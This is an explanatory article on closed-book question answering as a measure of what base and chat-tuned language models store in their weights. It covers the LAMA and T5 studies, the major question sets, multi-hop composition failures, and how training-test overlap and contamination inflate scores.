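# Closed-book question answering as a test of what base and chat-tuned language models know

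## What a closed-book test asks of a language model

In closed-book question answering, a tester asks a language model factual questions without giving it documents or a search tool, then compares its answers with reference answers. Because the model cannot look anything up, researchers take a right answer as a sign that it stores the fact internally, and the share of right answers over a large set of questions as a rough measure of how much it stores. The method took shape in 2019 and 2020. Researchers now also use it to compare a model before and after the training that turns it into a chat assistant, to find out whether the model loses any facts in that training.

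### Where the facts come from

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, developers run the model over a vast body of text and repeatedly adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. This favours learning facts as well as grammar, because a model predicts better if it puts a high probability on "Lima" after "The capital of Peru is".

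*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, attributes most of a model's knowledge to pre-training. The team trained its 7-billion-parameter model on about 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. The model's weights take up 18 gigabytes, while the training data the team released takes up 21.6 terabytes, more than a thousand times as much. The weights cannot hold a copy of the text, so they keep only some of the information in it, and nobody chooses fact by fact what they keep.

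Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with the answer or with more questions, as a quiz page would. Developers then use post-training to make the model useful in conversation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it on example prompts paired with good replies. In preference training, they train it to favour the better of two replies. In reinforcement learning, they sample its answers and train it to make those that earn a reward more likely. The result is a chat-tuned model, which developers often label "instruct" or "it".

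In a closed-book test, a language model sees only the question and has to answer from its weights. For example, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", and the model has to produce "Oasis". In an open-book test, the model also gets a passage, such as an encyclopedia article on the club, and only needs to find the name there. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small open models under both conditions on Natural Questions, a set built from real web searches. A passage containing the answer multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest model and by 1.9 for the largest, which answered more questions correctly without one.

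### From a right answer to stored knowledge

The reasoning behind the test is that the question does not contain the information needed to answer it and the model has no other source, so the information in a correct answer came from the model's weights. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) states without qualification that under closed-book conditions "any correctly answered question reflects knowledge stored within the model's parameters". Researchers call this parametric knowledge.

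If models store facts in their weights, models with more weights should score higher, and they do. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) fits a line to the factual accuracy of 93 open models and finds that each tenfold increase in weights adds about 15.9 percentage points. The line accounts for 91% of the variation. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and among 41 of them the total number of weights predicted accuracy much better than the number in use, which fits the storage idea especially well. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a similar trend across 16 models, but Llama models fall consistently above the line and Gemma and Qwen models below it, so the training recipe or the data must matter too.

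A trend across models does not protect the inference for a single answer, and it can fail in both directions. To begin with, a right answer can have other causes. One is luck, whose effect is easy to calculate when the options are fixed. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the facts and picks blindly among five options for the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.2, and solving for *k* gives (accuracy − 0.2) / 0.8. *CLADE* (2026) applies this to a small model choosing the disease linked to a drug. The model was right 25.1% of the time, which sounds like a quarter of the facts and works out at about 6%. (The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing. A model that could rule out two options of the five would break it.)

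Free-form questions allow no such correction, because nobody knows the chance rate and an educated guess can do much better than a blind one. In *BERT is Not a Knowledge Base (Yet)*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT, an early Google language model, for the native languages of French actors. It answered French for Jean Marais and Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname. The answer for Marais is correct, but it is little evidence of what the model had stored about him, since his name was enough to guess from.

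A wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when shown the original article text leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer ordinary questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without reasoning first. For example, a model may complete a passage about Oasis with the name of the club but fail to answer which band first played there.

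The size of that gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them reversed so that the subject became the answer. A looser standard for "known" would shrink the gap but probably would not close it, because letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not give directly, and reasoning adds no outside information.

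### How the test began

The idea of questioning a language model as if it were a database goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). Petroni and colleagues built a test called LAMA (for "language model analysis") by turning facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap correctly. Without any training for the task, each model ranked about 21,000 candidate words, and the main score was the share of facts for which it ranked the right word first.

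The largest part of LAMA held about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia. BERT's larger version got 32.3% of them right. A conventional system that extracted facts from the sentences stating them got 33.8%, even with generous help in matching names. This near-tie made the paper well known. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact scored 22.0%. For one-to-one facts, such as capitals, this baseline scored under 2% and BERT scored 74.5%. For facts with many possible partners, BERT led by little more than two points. The evidence that BERT stores facts is therefore very strong for the first type and thin for the second.

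Petroni and colleagues used one wording per fact and noticed that other wordings sometimes did better, so they called their scores a lower bound on what the models know. The scores are a lower bound only if the right answers reflect knowledge, and they granted that BERT might not have been right "for the right reasons". Poerner and colleagues then removed the facts that can be guessed from a name, such as that the Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat. BERT's score dropped by 5 to 10 points, but much of it remained.

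A much later experiment tested the link with the training text directly. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models on the same corpus, one on the original text and the other with the names of people, places and organisations replaced by placeholders. At 3 billion parameters, closed-book accuracy on LAMA was 40.3% for the ordinary model and 3.8% for the other. Some of that difference probably comes from the test, since their method also puts placeholders into the questions, and a model can't work out where a person was born if the question doesn't name them.

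LAMA's gapped sentences with one-word answers were not much like the questions people ask. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used ordinary questions and named the task closed-book question answering, comparing the model to a student who must memorise everything before a closed-book exam. They took T5, a Google model pre-trained to restore missing stretches of text, and fine-tuned it on pairs of questions and answers with no accompanying documents. They then tested it on new questions from Natural Questions and WebQuestions, which are both drawn from web queries, and TriviaQA, which is drawn from quiz websites. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer, ignoring case, articles and punctuation. Scores rose with model size on all three sets.

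| System | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA (development set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| T5-11B, more pre-training on names and dates | 11 billion | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| Strongest system that retrieved documents | – | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

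The fifth row comes from 100,000 further steps of pre-training on Wikipedia sentences with the names and dates blanked out. The extra steps helped a lot on TriviaQA, which suggests that ordinary pre-training had left many facts out or made them hard to retrieve. The original T5 had also practised some reading comprehension during pre-training. To rule out any help from this, Roberts and colleagues repeated the work with a version pre-trained only on unlabelled text, and its best scores were slightly higher, at 35.2, 42.8 and 51.9. A model with no documents therefore narrowly beat the best retrieval system on WebQuestions and trailed it by about six points on the other two sets, which was a striking result at the time.

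Researchers suspected that strict matching hid some right answers, so they checked by hand 150 Natural Questions answers that automatic marking had rejected. Only 62% were truly wrong. Correcting for the rest, and leaving out questions that nobody could answer without more context, raised the score to 57.8.

The weakness of this test was the fine-tuning step, which shows the model many questions with their answers. Anything the model learns there counts as knowledge from pre-training. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, gave evidence of this using BART, a model similar in design to T5. After fine-tuning, BART scored 23–30% on the three sets that Roberts and colleagues had used, where many test questions resemble training questions. It scored 1.5% on questions taken from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set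 with little such overlap.

Their main experiment controlled what the model had read. They trained BART on a limited number of SQuAD passages and had it fill in blanked-out words that later served as answers. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about some of the passages and tested it with questions about the others. After reading 160 passages, BART restored 72.6% of the blanks and answered 6.5% of the questions correctly, by human marking. After 547 passages, it restored 66.3% of the blanks and answered 6.9% of the questions correctly. BART models that had never read the passages answered 4.3% and 4.9% correctly. Reading the passages therefore added about two correct answers out of 93 in the first test and six out of 306 in the second.

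Wang and colleagues recovered some of the missing answers by training the model to write out the relevant passage before answering, which raised the scores to 20.4% and 11.8%. When they tested recitation again after the question training, it had fallen from 72.6% to 10.9% in the smaller setting. Putting markers around passages and questions from the first stage of training onwards kept it at 51.4%. The experiment could not fully separate damage to the stored text from a model that was answering in the wrong format. The markers may have protected the memory or only made clear which task the model should do.

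BART is small, and a few hundred passages are very different from a pre-training corpus, but later work found the same gap between reciting and answering under more controlled conditions. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models pre-trained on biographies and then fine-tuned on questions about some of the people did poorly on questions about the rest, whatever the model's size or the length of training. Mixing questions into the pre-training fixed this, as did varying the text of the biographies. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) also reports that mixing in questions works. After training on biographies and questions together, its models of up to 210 million parameters reached about 80% on questions they had never seen. In real pre-training text, famous facts similarly appear in many wordings and often as questions, but obscure facts may not.

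### Why the test suits base/chat pairs

Closed-book scores are hard to compare across unrelated models because the models differ in size, data and training. A base model and the chat-tuned model made from it, a base/chat pair, share one pre-training run, so both start with the same stored knowledge. If the chat-tuned model scores lower, either post-training changed what the weights can produce or the test conditions favored the base model, for instance through a prompt that suits it better. Fine-tuning for the test is no longer needed, since work on GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a few solved examples in the prompt can replace it.

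Many researchers would expect the gap between base and chat-tuned models to be small. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style. The hypothesis dates from 2023, and post-training has grown since. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest *K2-Horizon* model used 330 billion tokens, about 2% of its pre-training, so it could easily have taught the model facts as well as style.

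The comparison also requires checking which base model the chat model descends from. *Coopshift* (2026) traces the ancestry of 21 released models and finds that the chat version of InternLM2 descends from InternLM2-Base, not from the similarly named InternLM2, which had additional pre-training. Comparing the chat model with InternLM2 would mix the effects of chat tuning with those of the extra pre-training. A newer complication is mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training that frontier models now generally include, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, this stage added about 1.9 trillion tokens, some of them already in the chat template, the markers that separate user and assistant turns. A "base" model from before mid-training has been trained on less text than its chat-tuned descendant, while one from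 after it has already been trained on conversations. The *K2-Horizon* team released checkpoints from every stage, so testers can choose which to compare, but with most models they are limited to the checkpoints the developer chose to release.

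## The question sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and later sets

Writing and checking thousands of questions is slow, so most testers borrow an existing set, often Natural Questions, TriviaQA or HotpotQA. All three began as tests of reading or search, in which a system had to find the answer in text paired with the question. For a closed-book test, researchers remove the text and keep the question and answer. How much this changes the question depends largely on whether it was written before or after the text was chosen.

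| Set | Who wrote the questions | Where the answers came from | Questions in the usual closed-book test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | People typing into Google | Annotators, who marked them on a Wikipedia page | 3,610 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts | The same trivia websites as the questions | 11,313 |
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers looking at two Wikipedia paragraphs | The same workers | 7,405 |

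### Natural Questions

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built *Natural Questions* from queries to the Google search engine. They took queries of eight words or more that several users had typed within a short period, discarded most of those that were not questions, and kept the ones for which a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results. For each question, one of about 50 annotators looked at the page and, if it answered the question, marked the passage that did so, usually a paragraph, and where possible a short answer inside it. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the short answer is "jet-black". Annotators found a passage for 49% of the questions and a short answer or a yes/no for 36%. Google released 307,373 questions for training and 7,830 for development, and kept 7,842 as a hidden test set.

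The closed-book version of Natural Questions comes from *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019). Lee and colleagues wanted to test systems that search all of Wikipedia, so they needed questions with no page attached. They kept only questions with a short answer, dropped answers longer than five tokens and discarded the pages. Because the official test set is hidden, they tested on the 3,610 development questions that remained. Later closed-book work adopted this version. For example, *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the same 3,610 questions for its closed-book test, but 12,836 for a reading test also called Natural Questions. A score on Natural Questions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

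Dropping the pages removes part of the original task, which was to notice when a page did not contain the answer. Every question in the open version has an answer, so a model scored on plain accuracy never gains by declining to answer. The page also clarified what a question meant. Lee and colleagues give the example "How many districts are in the state of Alabama?", with the answer seven. The supporting passage is about congressional districts, but the question doesn't specify the kind, so a model that counts school or court districts will be marked wrong.

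The set's main strength is that the people asking did not know the answers, so their questions contain few hints. But annotators had to find the answers separately, and they saw only a page that the search engine had picked. Lee and colleagues warn that this can bias the answers somewhat towards whatever the search engine returns.

### TriviaQA

For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) first collected questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They then looked for text to go with them by searching Bing for each question and fetching Wikipedia articles on the people and things it mentioned. They removed documents that did not contain the answer, which left 95,956 questions with about six documents each. One question is "Who was the female member of the 1980's pop music duo, Eurythmics?" (Annie Lennox).

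Removing the documents affects TriviaQA least of the three sets. Quiz writers expect people to answer from memory, so each question has to make sense by itself. Lee and colleagues made the closed-book version of this set too, from a larger release that also includes questions for which the search found no document containing the answer. The closed-book test set has 11,313 questions.

Quiz writers know the answer and tend to put several clues in the question. One question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. Joshi and colleagues point out that the last clue is enough to identify Brigham Young. In a closed-book test, each clue gives the model another route to the name, so a right answer shows that the model knows at least one of the three facts, but not which.

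TriviaQA is also marked more generously. In a sample of 200 of its answers, 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, and Joshi and colleagues accept any alternative name that Wikipedia lists for such answers. The largest T5 that Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned scored about 17 points higher on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, but some of that lead probably comes from clues and aliases rather than better knowledge of trivia.

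Lee and colleagues found indirect evidence that the wording of trivia questions helps systems answer them. Their trained search system beat BM25, a standard method that matches words, by about seven points on Natural Questions but lost to it by two on TriviaQA. Trivia questions apparently share more words with the texts that answer them. A model that has read those texts in pre-training may also benefit from the overlap, although this experiment did not test that.

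### HotpotQA

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) designed *HotpotQA* to contain questions that can't be answered from a single paragraph. They followed hyperlinks between the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, showed a crowd worker two linked paragraphs and asked for a question that needed both. One worker wrote "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" One paragraph, about a college basketball tournament, names Buddy Hield as the most valuable player, and the other, about Hield, gives his team as the Sacramento Kings. Yang and colleagues call Hield the bridge entity because he connects the two facts, though the question never mentions him. Researchers call such questions two-hop, or multi-hop when there may be more steps.

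Workers produced 112,779 valid questions for HotpotQA, most of them for training. The two official test sets of 7,405 questions each are not public, as *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) notes. Researchers without access to them use the development set instead, which also has 7,405 questions.

Removing the paragraphs does more harm in HotpotQA than in the other sets. The worker wrote each question with both paragraphs in view, so the question could omit details such as the date. Hield has left the Kings since Yang and colleagues downloaded Wikipedia in October 2017, so a model that knows his later career will get the question about him wrong. Yang and colleagues also built the "hard" development set from questions that a 2018 reading model could not answer with confidence even with the paragraphs, so "hard" has little to do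 with how difficult the answers are to recall.

The larger problem is that a two-hop question without passages tests whether the model can recall each fact and whether it can join them. Suppose it recalls each fact 70% of the time, independently of the other. It then has both facts for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions, so it would score about 49% if it always joined them and about 24% if it joined them half the time.

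A model's recall of the two facts is probably not independent. If it recalls each fact 70% of the time, it could recall both for anywhere from 40% to 70% of questions. Independence would give 49%, but two articles that link to each other are likely to be both well known or both obscure, which would push the true figure higher. Recall also can't be worked out from the score alone. Even under independence, a model would score 35% if it recalled 59% of the facts and always joined them, or if it recalled 84% and joined them half the time.

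HotpotQA also includes comparison questions, such as "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" (the answer is yes). In a sample of 100 questions from the development and test sets, 27 were of this kind. A blind guess has a 50% chance of being right on a yes/no question or on a question about which of two named people is older. If every comparison question worked like that, blind guessing would add about 13 points of accuracy on the whole set. That figure is rough, because a sample of 100 leaves the 27% uncertain by about nine points either way, and some comparison questions don't offer a choice between two options.

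Results from Yang and colleagues are consistent with comparison questions being easy to guess. When their system had to search Wikipedia for the paragraphs instead of picking them out of ten, its exact-match score fell from 43% to 20% on bridge questions but only from 49% to 44% on comparison questions. They attribute the smaller drop to retrieval, because a comparison question usually names both things, which makes the right paragraphs easy to find. Guessing would produce the same pattern, so these scores don't show which explanation is right. A tester who cares about recall can avoid the issue by leaving out the comparison questions.

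### How often models fail to join facts they know

Press and colleagues called this failure the compositionality gap after testing GPT-3 family models on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the share of cases in which a model gets both single steps right but the combined question wrong, and finds that newer models have it too.

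*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. When asked about each step separately, the models answered 19 or 20 of the 20 questions correctly. When one question combined both steps, they got 11 or 12 right with one wording and between 11 and 14 with another. They often gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

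Part of the gap arises because a model may recall a fact correctly once and fail when asked for it in different words. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove this effect, using questions about the dates and order of events. It counted a case only if the model had answered each sub-question correctly and had also given consistent answers about every underlying fact across several paraphrases. Between 15% and 44% of the cases that passed the sub-question check rested on facts the model did not reliably know. Including these cases raised the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The usual measurement therefore overstates the gap, but the overstatement does not account for all of it.

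With the stricter check in place, three chat-tuned models gave stable answers about single facts at almost the same rate, 88% to 90%, and then differed enormously on questions that combined two facts:

| Model | Post-training | Stable on single facts | Failed to join two known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 87.7% | 0 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 89.9% | 3 of 25 |
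| DeepHermes-3 | Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning | 88.0% | 9 of 19 |

The samples are tiny, and the models do not share a base model, so the table cannot show that post-training caused the difference. If a model only has to say which of two events came first, DeepHermes-3's nine failures out of 19 are about what guessing would produce, while Qwen3-8B, with no failures in 17, could clearly do the task.

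A follow-up by Yu and colleagues gives better evidence about cause. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, further reinforcement learning on multi-step questions. On chains of four facts, failures to join known facts fell by 45 to 62 points, while stability on single facts changed by only one to three points. Post-training can evidently raise a multi-hop score a great deal while teaching the model hardly any facts. Some of the difference between a base model and its chat-tuned version on HotpotQA therefore probably comes from better joining of facts the model already knew.

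Yu and colleagues also tested three base models but could not measure how well they joined facts, because fewer than 15% of their answers on single facts were stable. They conclude that base models fail for lack of knowledge. That seems doubtful, because the tests used XML-structured inputs and outputs, which suit a chat-tuned model much better than one that only continues text. A base model that struggles with the format will appear to lack knowledge even if it has it.

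Larger models have become much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models immediately answer questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon). Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the three-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

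Greenblatt obtained the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro with help from filler in the prompt. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, which give a model more tokens to process but no information. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. Gemini 3 Pro's scores are also less certain because Google does not let users switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt used a trick to suppress the reasoning and marked any response that included it as wrong, but allows for a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

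Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied why a model that knows two facts may fail to combine them. They trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented entities and relations, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The training data contained every individual fact, but two-hop questions built from only some of them. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact was one of those used in the two-hop training questions. Otherwise, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model answered perfectly when asked for that fact alone.

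Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the order in which the model's layers run, from bottom to top. On a two-hop question, the lower layers work out the bridge, and the upper layers then have to look up the second fact from an internal representation of the bridge. But when the model learns a single fact, the lower layers learn to look it up, and the upper layers learn only to turn the result into a word. By the time the bridge is ready, the computation has already passed the layers that store the second fact. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the model in effect ran the same layers twice, and the failures largely disappeared.

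If real models work like this, written reasoning should help, because a model that writes "Buddy Hield" then processes the name as input from the bottom layer up and can look up his team in the usual way. Yu and colleagues found that allowing written reasoning cut failures to a third or a fifth of their previous level. Closed-book scores therefore depend heavily on whether the instructions allow written reasoning. A chat-tuned model that usually writes out the intermediate step should beat its base model on HotpotQA even if both store the same facts.

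### Finding out how much of a search test is memory

Closed-book runs can also check benchmarks meant to measure something else. For a benchmark of search ability, a model's score without search tools shows how many questions it could have answered anyway.

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) applies this check to search agents, which are models that browse the web over many steps. It tests six models on four benchmarks: BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, which both require long web searches; HLE, a set of expert-level exam questions; and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Each model attempted every question four times without tools. The score, pass@4, is the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once. Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, it ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

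Pass@4 is a lenient measure because it counts a question as correct if any of four attempts succeeds. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp, which would correspond to about 14% per attempt if every question were equally hard for it. Questions differ in difficulty, so the real rate per attempt is between 14% and 44.5%. The HLE scores are weaker evidence than the others, because a model can reason its way to an exam answer without the web. The BrowseComp result is stronger evidence, because BrowseComp was designed to have answers that are hard to find even with a browser.

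Scores with tools can almost completely hide how much of a model's performance comes from memory and how much from search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools and 69.8% with them, while MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% without tools and 73.0% with them.

In a related experiment, the models could search only a collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. The average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. The paper treats this as a fault because a good agent would keep a plausible answer when its search finds no support for it. The drop could also reflect caution, since many users would want a model to abandon a guess it can't confirm. The score doesn't show whether a model did that or was misled by irrelevant documents.

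To prevent models from answering from memory, the same researchers built a set of 335 questions, also called LiveBrowseComp. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they assembled the set, and they left out widely reported events. Every model they tested scored below 2% without tools. With tools, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about the same effort for both sets. Models trained later will have these facts in their training data, so a set like this needs regular replacement. Its owners can use closed-book tests to tell when to replace it.

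### Harder sets

A high score is the goal on sets meant for closed-book use, but once all the strong models score high, these sets no longer distinguish them. According to Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, leading models increasingly agree on the answers to common factual questions, which makes ordinary question answering a weaker way to rank them.

In 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer. The question writers looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong, which makes the set hard, but hardest for the models it was written against. In 2025, researchers at Google cut the set to 1,000 questions, corrected some of the answers, and published it as SimpleQA Verified.

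SimpleQA Verified comes much closer than HotpotQA to testing recall alone. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) report in *Thinking to Recall* that 903 of its 1,000 questions are labelled single-hop. They also show that the score still depends on whether the model can reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of the questions correctly. When they replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy rose to 26.2%. The repeated sentence contains no information, so the gain must come from the extra computation or from the model being in its reasoning mode. Accuracy was lower when the sentence appeared only once, which suggests that computation is at least part of the cause. Real reasoning helped more than the filler, but it helped no more on questions labelled complex than on simple ones, so splitting a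 question into steps cannot be the main benefit.

Pan and colleagues built ElephantBench, published in August 2026, from web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected. Model developers usually discard such pages, so the researchers expected them to contain facts that rarely appear in training data. They used a language model to find pairs of pages that contradicted each other about the same fact, and generated 8,254 questions from 4,127 of these disagreements. They kept a question only if the source documents and independent public sources supported both answers, and human reviewers made the final check. After removing duplicates, they had 1,094 questions.

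One question is "What birth date was reported for Mother Teresa?", and the reference lists both 26 and 27 August 1910. Some questions name their subject, as this one does, and others only describe it, for example as the nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, marks a reply complete if it gives every listed answer and nothing false, partial if it gives only some of them, and failed if it gives none or adds a wrong one.

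Kimi K3, the strongest of the 32 models, gave complete replies to 52.4% of the questions, and the weakest, the small Gemma 4 E2B, did so for 1.4%. Within the Qwen3.5 family, complete replies rose with size, from 1.7% at 2 billion parameters to 32.3% at 397 billion.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4 | 45.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4 | 47.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 2.7 |
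| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.8 | 56.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7 | 17.0 | 81.4 |

The column of failures is the one that bears on ordinary recall. The three leading models gave at least one accepted answer and no wrong ones to about 97% of the questions, even though Pan and colleagues had sought out obscure facts. A set drawn from the same pages with one answer per question would hardly separate these models. The larger models do differ in whether they mention both accounts, but this depends partly on answering style. For example, Mother Teresa was born on 26 August and baptised the next day, which is probably where the other date comes from. A model that knows both dates but gives only the correct one gets a partial mark. Since post-training affects how many alternatives a model offers, a difference in complete replies between a base model and its chat-tuned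 version could reflect answering style as much as knowledge.

### Choosing a set for a base/chat pair

The difficulty of a question set needs to suit the models being tested. Qwen3.5-2B gave a complete reply to only 18 of the 1,094 ElephantBench questions. If further training made it forget half of those answers, its score would fall by nine questions, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. TriviaQA and Natural Questions are better for small models, since the largest T5's scores on them left room to rise or fall. Common-fact questions are too easy for the strongest models, which are better tested on complete replies in ElephantBench or on SimpleQA Verified, where a 2025 model answering without reasoning still missed most of the questions.

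Larger sets also give more precise scores. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions is about 0.9 points either way on TriviaQA, 1.6 on Natural Questions and 3 on SimpleQA Verified or ElephantBench. The top three models in the ElephantBench table are therefore tied. Testers can compare a base model with its chat-tuned version more precisely, because both answer the same questions, by counting how many each gets right that the other gets wrong. This count usually reveals even a one-point loss on TriviaQA's 11,313 questions, but on a set of 1,000 the same loss is a net difference of ten questions, which a change in the wording of the prompt could also produce.

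## What a right or wrong answer says about the training data

A closed-book score measures what a model learned in pre-training only if its right answers come from the pre-training text and its wrong answers are about facts it did not learn. But a model may answer correctly because it guessed or because its fine-tuning data included the test question and answer. It may also have learned a fact and still be marked wrong because the question is ambiguous or the reference answer is wrong. Most of these errors affect a base model and its chat-tuned version about equally, but leaked test questions tend to favour the chat-tuned version.

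### Test questions that repeat training questions

The classic sets include training questions, and the first closed-book systems were trained on them. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked how much the test questions differ from the training questions. For each of 1,000 test questions from each set, they found up to 50 training questions with similar answers, and annotators marked any that asked the same thing.

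| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test answers that also occur as training answers | 63.6% | 71.7% | 57.9% |
| Test questions that paraphrase a training question | 32.5% | 33.6% | 27.5% |

Most of the paraphrases are nearly copies. For example, Natural Questions has "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" as a test question and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" as a training question. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two.

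Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on repeated and new questions. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B, no documents | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, no documents | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
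| Fusion-in-Decoder, which retrieves documents | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

Questions repeated from the training data make up about a third of the test and supplied roughly 25 of T5's 36.6 points. BART did no better than a program that only copies the answer to the most similar training question.

The drop from 77.2 to 9.4 exaggerates the effect of memorised questions, because the questions with new answers are also harder. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, nearly always appear somewhere in the training set, so the new answers tend to be unusual ones. The system with documents also scored lower on these questions, but its score was a third below its overall score, while T5's was three quarters below. Much of T5's overall score therefore did come from the training questions.

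Few-shot prompting mostly removes this problem for a base model, which sees only a handful of training questions in the prompt. The problem comes back if the training questions also appear in the pre-training text or the post-training data.

### Test questions in the pre-training text

*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for finding exact strings in web-scale text, lists several ways a benchmark question can end up in that text. The benchmark may have come from the web, other quizzes may have copied the question, blogs and papers may quote it as an example, or a web page may happen to contain the same item. Most of the contaminated items contained the question and the answer together. TriviaQA is especially exposed because its questions came from trivia websites that a web crawler can also read.

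This kind of leak does less harm to a test of facts than to a test of reasoning. A model that learned from a quiz page that Annie Lennox sang in Eurythmics still learned the fact in pre-training, which is what the test is supposed to detect. But it may not be able to produce the fact if the question is worded differently.

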